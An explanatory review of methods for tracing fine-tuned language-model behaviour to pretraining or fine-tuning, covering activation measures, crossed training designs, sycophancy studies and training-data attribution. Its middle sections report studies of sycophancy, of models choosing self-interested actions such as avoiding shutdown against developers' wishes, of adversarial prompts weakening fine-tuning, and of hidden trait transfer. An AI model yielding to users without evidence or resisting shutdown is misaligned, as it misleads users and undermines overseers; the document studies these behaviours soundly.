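They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects. On average, choosing α changed scores by between −0.4 points (Vicuna 13B on the humanities) and +4.7 points (Llama 2 7B, also on the humanities), and Gemma 7B's scores hardly changed. The best α could be above or below 1, so we can't tell from a gain alone whether fine-tuning had helped or harmed the model's knowledge.

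### Chats and web text

If TuCo measures how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's output, it should be higher on chats, which resemble fine-tuning data, than on web pages, which resemble pretraining data. Nuti and colleagues compared TuCo on 97-token passages of web text and on conversations from a dataset for training assistants. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a random chat has a higher TuCo than a random web passage. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that neither kind of text tends to have a higher TuCo.

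| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B | 1.00 |
| Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B | 0.99 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.89 |
| Zephyr Gemma 7B | 0.63 |

The separation is nearly perfect for most models but poor for Zephyr Gemma. Some adversarial prompts also lowered TuCo, which suggests that they work partly by weakening the influence of fine-tuning.

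Some of the difference between chats and web text may come from formatting. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) points out that a base model was never trained on the special markers of a chat format, so comparing its activations with those of the chat version can mix the effects of formatting and training. In the chat formats that Nuti and colleagues list, the last token of a prompt belongs to the template, and in the crosscoder experiments, the changes from chat training were concentrated on template tokens. If only the chats had this format, a high score on them is weaker evidence about their content.

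### Comparing final activations instead

An investigator could run each model separately and compare only their final activations. Nuti and colleagues object that fine-tuning can change the computation without changing the final activations, and they give a small example. The formulas printed with the example do not match its table, so this version follows the table. Both models start from zero, and h is any vector.

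- In the pretrained model, layer 1 adds h, and layer 2 adds a copy of whatever it receives. The result is h + h = 2h.
- In the fine-tuned model, layer 1 adds 2h, and layer 2 adds nothing. The result is also 2h.

Comparing the results shows no effect of fine-tuning. For TuCo, the pretraining and fine-tuning components of layer 1 are both h. At layer 2, the pretrained layer would have added 2h to its input, but the fine-tuned layer adds nothing, so the components are 2h and −2h. The pretraining components sum to 3h and the fine-tuning components to −h, so TuCo is 1/4.

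The two measures also diverged in a real model. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a series of harmless questions, each answered "No", and then one more question. As they added examples, the difference between the final activations at first shrank, while TuCo rose. They interpreted the rise as growing activity in parts of the model that fine-tuning created, even though the output no longer changed. That is possible, but neither measure can show whether the extra activity has any effect.

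### What the percentage leaves out

In the example with h, the pretraining component sums to 3h, although the pretrained model on its own adds only 2h. The extra h appears because fine-tuning doubled the activation that layer 2 receives. TuCo counts this indirect effect of fine-tuning as part of the pretraining component.

The error can be large. Suppose the activation is a single number that starts at 0. In the pretrained model, layer 1 adds nothing and layer 2 adds ten times what it receives, so the result is 0. Fine-tuning changes only layer 1, which now adds 1. Layer 2 then adds 10, and the result is 11. All 11 units result from fine-tuning, but layer 2 is identical in both models, so its 10 units go into the pretraining component and TuCo is 1 / (10 + 1), or 9%. The same happens in a real model when fine-tuning changes something at earlier tokens and a pretrained attention layer copies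 it to the last token.

Opposite changes also cancel. If the example had a third layer that added nothing in the pretrained model and subtracted 1 in the fine-tuned one, the fine-tuning component would be 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. TuCo would then be 0%, even though the fine-tuned model gives 10 and the pretrained model gives 0.

Nuti and colleagues do prove that two models must end close together if the fine-tuning component stays small, but the theorem concerns a different quantity. It takes the running totals of both components after each layer and uses β, the highest value that the ratio reaches anywhere along the way. The final activations then differ by at most

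L × M × (1 + B)^L × β / (1 − β),

where L is the number of layers, M the largest possible output of a pretrained layer, and B a limit on how much such a layer can magnify a small change in its input. In the three-layer example, the running total after layer 1 is all fine-tuning, so β is 1 and the theorem sets no limit. TuCo uses only the final totals, so that the shares for pretraining and fine-tuning add up to 100%, and it loses the guarantee. Even for β, the limit can be very loose. With 32 layers and B = 1, the factor (1 + B)^L is about 4.3 billion.

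Finally, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on the answer. If the model's score for "30" is 5.0 and its score for "60" is 4.9, adding 0.2 to the second changes the answer, even if that change is small relative to the rest of the activation. A much larger change might not affect the score of any word the model was likely to choose. TuCo can still be useful for sorting prompts by how strongly they engage the fine-tuned weights, but a TuCo of 20% does not mean that fine-tuning caused a fifth of the answer. In the examples above, the result depends on an interaction between both sets of weights, which factorial experiments can measure but a single percentage cannot show.

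### Setting the component to zero

The scaling experiment avoids part of this problem. With α = 0, every layer does what the pretrained layer would do and receives activations that fine-tuning hasn't altered, so both the direct and indirect effects disappear. In the three-layer example, the result falls from 10 to 0, even though TuCo was 0%.

In *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Amazon on models that read both images and text. They fine-tuned the models to name what a photo shows, with many examples of ten classes and very few of ten others. For food, they used up to 750 photos of each common dish and five of each rare one. The prompt described the classes in words. After fine-tuning, the models often recognised the rare classes less well than before.

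Removing the fine-tuning component reversed this. Recognition of rare dishes rose from 67.9% to 89.2%, and of rare aircraft from 34.3% to 77.7%, so the pretrained knowledge was evidently still available. Using a different set of descriptions from the one used in training also recovered some of it, but gave no advantage once the fine-tuning component was removed.

TuCo was lower with the new descriptions in all 16 models tested, as Ben Baruch and colleagues had predicted. But it fell about as much for common classes, where the new descriptions made recognition slightly worse on average, as for classes where they improved it.

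Settings between 0 and 1 need more caution because they create a network that nobody trained. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes another such control, which blends the outputs of an added layer and the model's original bottom layer. Blending activations in early layers can damage the model, and it may then produce little more than a row of exclamation marks. An intermediate setting can therefore change an answer just by disrupting the computation.

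### Comparing probabilities

A simpler method compares how probable each model finds the same answer. *WavAlign* (2026), a study of spoken-dialogue models, takes an answer y that the fine-tuned model has written and calculates for each token

Δ_t = log p_tuned(y_t | x, y_<t) − log p_base(y_t | x, y_<t),

where x is the prompt and y_<t is the answer so far. If the shop's assistant gives "60" a probability of 0.8 and the starting model gives it 0.1, Δ is log 8, or about 2.1. Added up over the answer, these differences show how many times more probable fine-tuning made that exact wording. Each model runs with its own weights throughout, so indirect effects count. The shop needs only the probabilities, which some online services provide.

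But Δ measures wording as well as content. A fine-tune that taught the assistant to begin with "Great question!" could produce a large total even if both models gave the same return period. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) ran into this problem when comparing the first tokens of answers. The pretrained model gave common words such as "the" more probability than the fine-tuned models did, so the study compared only the fine-tuned model's ten highest-scoring tokens and rescaled their probabilities. In the mattress example, it makes sense to look at Δ for the "60" alone. *TuneShift-KD* (2026) applies a similar comparison to whole answers to find prompts that draw on what a model learned in fine-tuning.

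Comparing token ranks gives a cruder result that is easier to read. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) finds the rank of each token of the tuned model's answer among the base model's predictions for the next token. A token is "unshifted" if it ranks first, "marginal" if second or third, and "shifted" if lower. *The Imitation Game* (2026) used this test on models trained to reason. It found that 78.9% of tokens were unshifted and 5.5% shifted after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 95.1% and 0.2% after GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

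Reinforcement learning can strongly affect whether an answer is correct even when it changes only a few percent of the tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, compared a Qwen model with 32 billion weights to versions trained by reinforcement learning, using problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. One of these versions, SimpleRL, had almost the same next-token probabilities as the base model at more than 98% of positions. The team then let the base model write the solutions but took the next token from SimpleRL wherever the two models disagreed strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per solution, or 4%, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which is SimpleRL's own level. Inserting about 29 tokens from the base model into each SimpleRL solution lowered SimpleRL's accuracy to the base model's level.

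These swaps test causes, which a count of changed tokens cannot do. But they need both models at every step to find where the models disagree. The accuracies are also averages over many solutions, so they don't identify the decisive token in any one solution.

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) reports that copying activations from a preference-tuned model into its base model raised a score based on the probabilities of answers, while random noise hardly affected it. Copying the base model's activations into the tuned model also had little effect. The tuned activations were therefore enough to produce some of the new behaviour in the base model, but replacing them did not remove it from the tuned one. An investigator who ran only the second test might have concluded that those activations played no part.

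## Which stage of training is responsible for a behaviour?

Suppose the furniture shop tests its assistant on 100 questions about returns. The starting model gives too generous a deadline in 25 answers, and the fine-tuned assistant does so in 60. This increase is the effect of the shop's chats on one starting model. Fine-tuning another model on the same chats, with the same outdated deadline, might have produced no increase, or one twice as large. Finding out how much the result depends on the chats and how much on the model requires varying both.

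In a *crossed design*, an investigator trains all four combinations of two base models and two tuning datasets. The results show whether a dataset has the same effect on both models, which comparing one base model with its tuned version cannot show.

### When effects add and when they interact

Suppose the shop can start from model A or model B, and can use either old chats, from when the limit was 60 days, or new ones. The invented numbers below are the percentage of answers that give too generous a deadline.

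| Starting model | New chats | Old chats |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 60% |

Old chats add 20 points whichever model the shop uses, and model B adds 30 points whichever chats it uses. The worst combination is therefore 50 points above the best, and it is fair to attribute 60% of that difference to the model and 40% to the chats.

Now suppose the results are these:

| Starting model | New chats | Old chats |
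|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 60% |

The best and worst combinations are the same as before, but old chats now add 10 points to model A and 30 to model B. If the shop moves from the best combination to the worst by changing the model first, the model adds 20 points and the chats then add 30, so the model's share is 40%. If the shop changes the chats first, they add 10 points and the model then adds 40, so the model's share is 80%. Both calculations are correct, and the table gives no reason to prefer either. The share depends on the order in which the investigator imagines swapping the parts. The order of training doesn't settle which calculation to use, because all four assistants were pretrained before they were fine-tuned.

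The trouble comes from the *interaction*, the part of the effect that appears only when model B and the old chats come together:

60 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 20 points.

In the first table, the same sum is 60 − 40 − 30 + 10 = 0. Removing one stage at a time, as Zhang, Du and colleagues do to define a stage's effect, doesn't avoid the problem. In the second table, going back to model A lowers the error rate by 40 points and going back to new chats lowers it by 30. These add up to 70 points, but there are only 50 to explain.

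Whether an interaction exists can also depend on the scale. In the second table, old chats double the error rate for both models, and model B triples it for both kinds of chat. The interaction disappears when the effects are measured as ratios, because they multiply (2 × 3 = 6).

### Splitting the difference by convention

One common way to get a single answer is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. It averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could join. In the second table, the model contributes (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 points and the chats contribute (10 + 30) / 2 = 20, so each is credited with half of the interaction.

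The Shapley value has attractive properties, such as shares that always add up to the total and no share for a part that never changes anything. But halving the interaction is still a choice. Someone could instead divide it in proportion to what each part does alone (20 to 10), which would give the model 67% and the chats 33%.

The Shapley split is also 60% to 40% in both tables, although the shop should make a different decision in each case. A shop that knew only that the chats account for 20 points might expect new chats to lower the error rate by that much. In the second table, they would lower it by 30 points with model B and by 10 with model A. The four original numbers are more useful than any split and take up hardly more space.

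Adding stages quickly makes the experiment expensive. Three stages with two versions each need eight trained models, and ten stages need 1,024.

### Swapping instruction datasets

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a method they call *cross-tuning* to find out where language models get their cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have described in people. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction datasets originally used to tune them, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each model on each dataset three times, producing 12 models. The three runs used different random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the initial values of the adapter.

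The researchers tested 32 biases, including anchoring, the framing effect and loss aversion. Each test compares a neutral question with one that contains a trigger for the bias. To test anchoring, for instance, they asked the model what share of a resource it would allocate to some purpose, with or without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The score runs from −1 to 1, where a positive value means the model errs in the same direction as people and zero means no consistent effect.

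The published scores show why comparing a base model with its tuned version is not enough. One test measures whether the believability of a conclusion affects the model's judgement of an argument. On valid arguments, the two base models score close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5), while their original tuned versions score −0.32 and 0.50. Cross-tuning shows that the direction of the bias depends on the base model, although either pair alone would suggest that instruction tuning had created the bias. The table gives average scores over three seeds for this test and two others.

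| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The base model has a large effect on belief bias and framing, while the fine-tuning dataset has almost none. Loss aversion shows the opposite pattern, with both base models scoring higher after fine-tuning on Tulu-2 than on Flan. Whether pretraining or fine-tuning is responsible therefore depends on the bias, even within the same 12 models.

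To judge all the biases together, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and asked whether the points group better by base model or by dataset. Their main measure, the silhouette score, compares a model's average distance a to its own group with its average distance b to the other group:

(b − a) / max(a, b).

This measure of separation is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by dataset 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. With scores for individual scenarios instead of averages, grouping by base model still scored higher than grouping by dataset (0.066 against 0.034), but the dataset's effect was also statistically significant. The same pattern appeared in six models that other teams had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

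The base model evidently has the stronger effect, but 0.104 is a weak separation. On average, models with different base models were only about 12% farther apart than models with the same one. Chance also matters more than the paper's summary suggests. In three runs of T5 on Flan, the score for favouring one's own group was −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67. In three runs of OLMo on Tulu-2, the score for preferring the status quo was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Averages over three such runs are still rough, and they correlated with the original tuned models' scores at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

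The conclusion that biases come mainly from pretraining is also stronger than the experiment supports. OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and pretraining data, so swapping one for the other changes all three. The main experiment used only two base models and two datasets. It also used LoRA adapters and a small sample of Flan (350,000 of 15 million examples), which may have limited how much the tuning could change. The experiment supports the claim that the choice between these two base models matters more than the choice between these two datasets, but a dataset chosen to remove a bias might have a much larger effect.

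### Following sycophancy through training

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about another behaviour, sycophancy, which is the tendency to give in to a user who offers an opinion or an objection but no new evidence. They tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 lineages of open models. A lineage is the path from a base model's early training to one released model.

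A typical test begins with a short story, such as one about someone who knowingly put peanuts in cookies for an allergic friend. The model is asked whether this was morally wrong or acceptable, but Huang and Cai write its first answer themselves so that every checkpoint starts from the same verdict. They run each story with both verdicts. The user then states the opposite opinion, asks something like "Are you sure?", or makes a neutral remark. Huang and Cai measure yielding by how much more often the model abandons its verdict under pressure than after the neutral remark.

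In most lineages, models were already sycophantic before post-training, so post-training did not generally create the behaviour, although many people blame it. Between base model and release, sycophancy typically changed by about 0.11, rising in some lineages and falling in others. The behaviour began at different points in different models. In OLMo-3 7B, the measure for opposing opinions rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when the developers added instruction data in the middle of base training. In Apertus v1 8B, it rose from 0.10 to 0.27 with supervised fine-tuning.

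The amount can stay the same while the questions on which a model yields change completely. Huang and Cai call the pattern over 240 questions the *item map*. To find out when the released model's map forms, they try to predict it from an earlier checkpoint. They begin with that checkpoint's answers *without* pressure, because a model may abandon some verdicts whatever the user says. They then add the earlier checkpoint's own map and calculate

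I = 1 − E_with / E_without,

where E is the squared error on questions left out of the fit. If adding the map reduces the error from 100 to 15, then I is 0.85. A value of 0 means that the earlier map adds nothing.

The median value for base models was only 0.03, and the highest in 29 lineages was 0.31. In K2-Horizon, another family of open models, the map stayed fairly stable between checkpoints late in base training but still predicted little of the released model's map. A pattern can thus be well established at the end of pretraining and then disappear in post-training.

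A model's own later checkpoints predicted its final map much better than its *siblings*, the other models trained from the same base. For opposing opinions, the value of *I* after preference tuning was between 0.85 and 0.98 in the six released models for which the comparison was possible, while the best sibling reached at most 0.44. When the user disagreed about the peanut cookies, the rate at which one descendant of Llama 3.1 8B abandoned its verdict rose from 12% to 94%, while another's rose only from 49% to 60%.

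This affects how a company should choose its tests. Huang and Cai tried to identify the 20% of questions on which the released Tülu-3 70B yielded most. A list based on the model's own checkpoint after preference tuning was 90% right, while a list based on a sibling was 50% right and guessing would be 20% right. So if another company published a list of its own product's weak points, the list would help the furniture shop somewhat but would miss many of the questions that matter, even if both products had the same base model.

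A model's own checkpoints have an advantage partly because a checkpoint taken just before release has nearly the same weights as the released model. Huang and Cai acknowledge that they can tell when in training a change occurs but not what causes it, since the data, the training method and the amount of training all change together. They also had no repeat runs. Two copies of one model trained with different seeds might also have yielded on different questions, so some of the difference between siblings may be chance.

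Models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model behaved differently. Across all kinds of pressure, the OLMo-3 7B base predicted between 0.33 and 0.94 of the maps of its five RL-Zero descendants. With the models' own chat format, the range fell to 0.05 to 0.76. These results are compatible with the finding that reinforcement learning shifts fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning, and they suggest that how much of a base model's pattern survives depends on the kind of post-training.

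### Why these two studies can both be right

Itzhak and colleagues found that models built on the same base model resemble each other somewhat more than models built on different ones. Huang and Cai found that models with the same base yield on different questions. These findings are compatible, because models that share a base can differ a great deal and still be more alike than models that don't.

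The measures also differ. Itzhak and colleagues kept everything that tuned models have in common, while Huang and Cai first removed whatever they could predict from answers given without pressure. That step may remove much of what a model inherits. In the three lineages for which they give details, a pretraining checkpoint's answers without pressure explained as much as 30% to 45% of the released model's map. The base model is therefore a poor guide to the *additional* effect of pressure, but it still predicts some of the final pattern.

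Finally, loss aversion in a question about budgets and giving in to an insistent user are different behaviours and may well have different origins. Even among the cognitive biases, some varied with the dataset. Neither study justifies a general rule that behaviour comes from one stage, whether pretraining or post-training.

### Changing only what a model reads in pretraining

Both studies used base models that other people had already trained. Isolating the effect of pretraining data requires training otherwise identical base models on different text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of invented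 documents about AI systems in difficult situations. In one model's documents the systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. All four models then went through identical post-training.

Each test question gave the model a choice between two actions, one of which served the AI's own interests against its developers' wishes (avoiding shutdown, for example). The table shows how often the base models chose this misaligned action. Tice and colleagues had generated documents about situations similar to those in the "matched" questions, but not for the "other" questions.

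| Pretraining text | Matched questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Part of the effect survived post-training. On matched questions, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. Both models had the same post-training, so the 25-point gap must come from pretraining or from chance differences between training runs. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, becausexa run took about 20,000 processor-hours, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

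The documents about badly behaved AI made the base model worse than the ordinary one (51% against 45%), but after post-training it was better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Any claim that these documents did harm or good has to specify the post-training that followed.

The post-training data also mostly concerned other dangers, such as toxic language and requests for harmful information. The effects of early training may have lasted partly because later training did not counteract them, much as image classifiers kept reacting to a yellow square that never appeared in the new data. Post-training aimed at deception and power-seeking might have closed the gap.

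Timing within base training seems to matter less. Tice and colleagues report that adding the documents only in the final 10% of base training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could try this on an existing base model without repeating all of pretraining. But the result also makes "pretraining" a vague answer to where a behaviour came from, because a short late phase may be responsible for most of it.

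### When later training reverses an earlier influence

A much smaller experiment isolates the same kind of reversal. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, studied subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a preference for owls from a teacher's lists of numbers. Xu trained one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on numbers from a teacher with this preference and another on numbers from a neutral teacher. Xu then gave both copies the same further training, which included nothing from the first teacher.

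For each of the three versions of the further training, Xu measured how much more the owl-trained copy favoured the owl answer than the neutral copy did, as a difference in log-likelihood. The average over seven seeds was −0.658 with one version, +0.008 with another and +0.658 with the third. The influence that the copies carried into the further training was the same in all three cases.

A first-order approximation shows how this is possible. Let A be the difference between the two copies when the owl training stops, and let p be how strongly a small change in each part of the model at that point would affect the final preference, given the training still to come. The final effect is roughly the product

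Δ ≈ p · A.

Suppose A is (2, 1). The effect is 0.7 if the later training makes p equal to (0.3, 0.1), −0.7 if it makes p equal to (−0.3, −0.1), and zero if it makes p equal to (0.1, −0.2). A is the same in all three cases because only p depends on the later training.

Some of the influence was stored outside the weights, in the running average of recent updates that training programs usually keep. This average keeps pushing the weights in the same direction for a while. When Xu copied only the average from the owl-trained copy into the neutral one, the neutral copy's outputs stayed exactly the same at first, but its weights then drifted away from what they would have been. Reproducing the full effect took both the weights and the running average. A company that downloads a released model normally gets only the weights, so the running average matters mainly between stages that one developer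 runs without a break.

The results ranked the same way in all 12 seeds with Llama 3.2 1B, though the effects were smaller (−0.131, −0.017 and +0.090). But Xu had designed the three versions to push the effect in different directions. Reversals seem to be much rarer with ordinary training data in random order. Among seven seeds with six orders each, Xu points to one seed in which a single order gave a negative effect. The further training was also very short, at 8 or 16 updates. The experiment shows that the sign of an earlier influence can change, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

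### Estimating a stage's effect without retraining

Crossed experiments take a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues try to estimate the effect of skipping a stage from records of a single training run. They take the change that each update made to the weights, approximate how later updates would have carried it forward, and multiply the result by the sensitivity of the final behaviour to each weight. Adding these products over all the updates in a stage gives the stage's estimated effect. Like the approximation p · A, this method treats every change as small, so it leaves out interactions between the updates.

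Zhang and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining small models with one of three training stages left out. For a toxic-comment classifier, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.86 for the earliest stage and 0.98 and 0.97 for the later ones. For a face classifier, it rose from 0.55 for the earliest stage to 0.84 for the last, but for a chest X-ray classifier, the last stage had the lowest correlation (0.74).

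They also prove a limit on the error, which grows in proportion to

e^(2ηΛN),

where η is the learning rate, Λ describes how unstable the training is, and N is the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training. If ηΛ is 0.001, this factor is about 7 for a stage that began 1,000 updates before the end and about 485 million for one that began 10,000 updates before it. The actual error may be far smaller, but the guarantee is worthless for early stages of long runs. Pretraining is the earliest stage of all, and it is the one that developers can least afford to repeat. The method also needs detailed records of the whole run, which the furniture shop would have for its own fine-tune but not for anything its supplier did. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it can work for large models.

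## Can an answer be traced to pretraining data or fine-tuning data?

If the furniture shop learns that its fine-tune caused the "60 days", it still has to find the chats responsible. If the fault lies in pretraining, the developer has to do the same search over trillions of tokens. *Training-data attribution* tries to link an output to particular training examples. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines attribution by how the output would change if someone removed a training example or changed its weight.

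The direct way to test whether a training example affected an answer is to retrain the model without that example. Testing every example this way would take one training run per example, so researchers usually estimate the effect.

### The influence of one example

The best-known estimate is the *influence function*, which comes from statistics and which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. Take a model with trained weights θ and a training set of N examples. Removing example z changes a measure m of the answer to a question q by about

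(1/N) × ∇m(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

The terms are easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ) measures how training on z pushes each weight. The Hessian H measures how sharply the average loss over all examples curves around θ. Its inverse turns the push into a movement of the weights, which is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat and small where it curves sharply. ∇m(q, θ) converts that movement into its effect on the answer.

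A toy model has one weight, θ, which is the return period it predicts. Its loss on a chat that mentions z days is ½(θ − z)², so training sets θ to the average. With three chats that mention 30 days and one that mentions 60, θ is 37.5. The gradient for the 60-day chat is 37.5 − 60 = −22.5, H is 1, and m is θ, so ∇m is 1. The formula predicts that removing this chat changes the answer by −22.5 / 4, or about −5.6 days. The true change is −7.5 days, because the average falls to 30. The estimate is poor because one chat in four is a large part of the data. With 99 chats that mention 30 days and one that mentions 60, the formula gives −0.297 and the true change is −0.3.

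For real networks, practical methods have to approximate this formula, which is itself an approximation. In a model with a billion weights, H has a billion times a billion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models.

### When fine-tuning follows pretraining

A pretraining example can affect the shop's assistant only through the pretrained weights, which fine-tuning then changes. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to show how to trace an example's influence through both stages.

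Chen and colleagues treat two cases. In the first, fine-tuning freezes the pretrained weights and trains new ones on top. Removing a pretraining example then affects the answer directly, through the frozen weights, and indirectly, because the new weights are trained to work with them. In the second case, fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and changes all of them. If the fine-tuning loss had a single minimum, training would end there from any starting point, and pretraining would have no influence. Real networks have many minima and usually end up near where they started, which Chen and colleagues represent by adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights.

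The one-weight model shows what the penalty does. Let pretraining leave the weight at θ_pt, and let fine-tuning minimise

(h/2)(θ − c)² + (α/2)(θ − θ_pt)²,

where c is the value that fits the shop's chats best, h is how strongly the chats determine it, and α is the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at θ = (hc + αθ_pt) / (h + α), so a fraction α / (h + α) of any change in θ_pt reaches the final model. If h is 1 and α is 0.1, that fraction is 9%, and a web page that shifted the pretrained value by 5 days shifts the final one by less than half a day. If the chats say nothing about return periods, h is 0 and the whole 5 days get through. Image classifiers kept reacting to yellow squares for much the same reason. But real fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, so α is the investigator's choice, and with α at 1 the fraction would be 50% instead of 9%.

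To test their scores, Chen and colleagues trained small image classifiers, removed one pretraining picture at a time, and repeated both pretraining and fine-tuning. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.62 and 0.47 in two tests with frozen weights, and 0.40 when fine-tuning could change all the weights. Tripling the amount of fine-tuning reduced the average influence of a pretraining picture from 0.22 to 0.15. Their language results are harder to interpret. Of 1,000 news sentences, the one that most influenced the classification of a tweet about Jeb Bush's tax cuts was about Gordon Brown and security in five provinces.

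Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, extended the method to language models with up to 3 billion weights. Their score is

∇m(q, θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ_pt),

where "pt" and "ft" mark the weights and Hessians of the two stages. The right-hand half carries z's push through pretraining, and the left-hand half carries the result through fine-tuning. A full derivation would also multiply the score by α. Leaving it out does not affect the ranking of documents, but the scores then no longer estimate the size of an effect.

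Bao and colleagues asked BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned language model, about facts stated in known sentences, and checked how highly each method ranked those sentences. At the better settings, the two-stage score beat both BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, and an influence function that ignores the first stage, but its rankings were still far from perfect. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* notes that published tests disagree on whether BM25 or gradient methods find such sentences better. A sentence that states a fact also may not be what taught it to the model, and Bao and colleagues did not retrain any model to check this.

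One of their examples shows the difference. Dolly, another fine-tuned model, answered that fortune cookies come from China. The Wikipedia article with the highest score explains that the cookies are not a Chinese tradition and that bakers in Kyoto made something very similar in the 19th century. The article is clearly relevant, but it contradicts the answer. The search also scored only articles that resembled the question, so it could not have found an influential text on another subject.

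Their formula assumes that fine-tuning changes all the weights, but a LoRA adapter keeps the original weights W frozen and trains only the new weights A and B. This is closer to the first case of Chen and colleagues, so their frozen-weight formula should apply in principle, although they tested it only on much smaller models with a classifier on top. LoRA makes it easier to trace an answer to the shop's own chats, because an investigator needs to calculate gradients only for the adapter.

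### Finding the same words

OLMoTrace is a public tool that searches the complete training data of the open OLMo models for passages that also appear word for word in an answer (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It does not use gradients. The training data for the largest of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The speed comes from an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Looking something up works as in a dictionary, and halving the list a little over 40 times is enough to find one place among 4.6 trillion. OLMoTrace then proceeds as follows:

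1. From each position in the answer, it looks up the rest of the answer. The neighbouring entries in the index show how many of the next words occur somewhere in the training data. The program keeps the longest matches, as long as they do not run across a sentence boundary.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which are long or contain rare words. An answer of 458 tokens keeps at most 23.
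3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches and combines passages from the same document.
5. It uses BM25 to sort the documents by their relevance to the whole conversation.

The search and retrieval take 4.46 seconds on average for an answer of about that length. GPT-4o rated the first document's relevance at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

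Liu and colleagues say that users should not interpret the documents OLMoTrace displays as causes of the answer. If "you have 60 days to return your mattress" appears on 5,000 web pages, deleting the displayed page would leave 4,999. The model might also have assembled the sentence from pages that word it differently. The source of a match also doesn't show which training stage was responsible for the phrase. Post-training data makes up 1.6 billion of the 4.6 trillion tokens, or about 0.03%, so a common phrase will nearly always match pretraining documents, even if post-training taught the model to use it.

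Exact matching can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a match into shorter fragments. In passages of more than 15 tokens, these fragments are so common that the true source no longer ranks first.

### Checking the scores by retraining

The best test of an attribution method is to remove the data it selects, retrain the model and see how it changes. Researchers often summarise such tests with the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). They remove many random subsets of the data, retraining after each removal, and predict each effect by adding up the scores of the removed examples. If three chats have scores of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, the predicted effect of removing all three is 0.4. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects,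 so 1 means the method puts the subsets in the right order and 0 means it does no better than chance.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, used this test on small language models that they trained from scratch on web text and invented arithmetic. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. They tested the models on 200 add-then-multiply problems. Their attribution method, MAGIC, follows the effect of each block of text through every later weight update.

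The method failed over a full training run of 30,518 updates. The quantity it carries backwards through training grew by 0.4–0.5% per update, and about 45% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Capping this growth produced finite scores, but their LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. When Lee and colleagues started from a saved checkpoint and traced only the next 100 updates, the median LDS in their larger model was between 0.86 and 0.99. A simpler method, which multiplies the gradients at the checkpoint and ignores later updates, scored close to zero.

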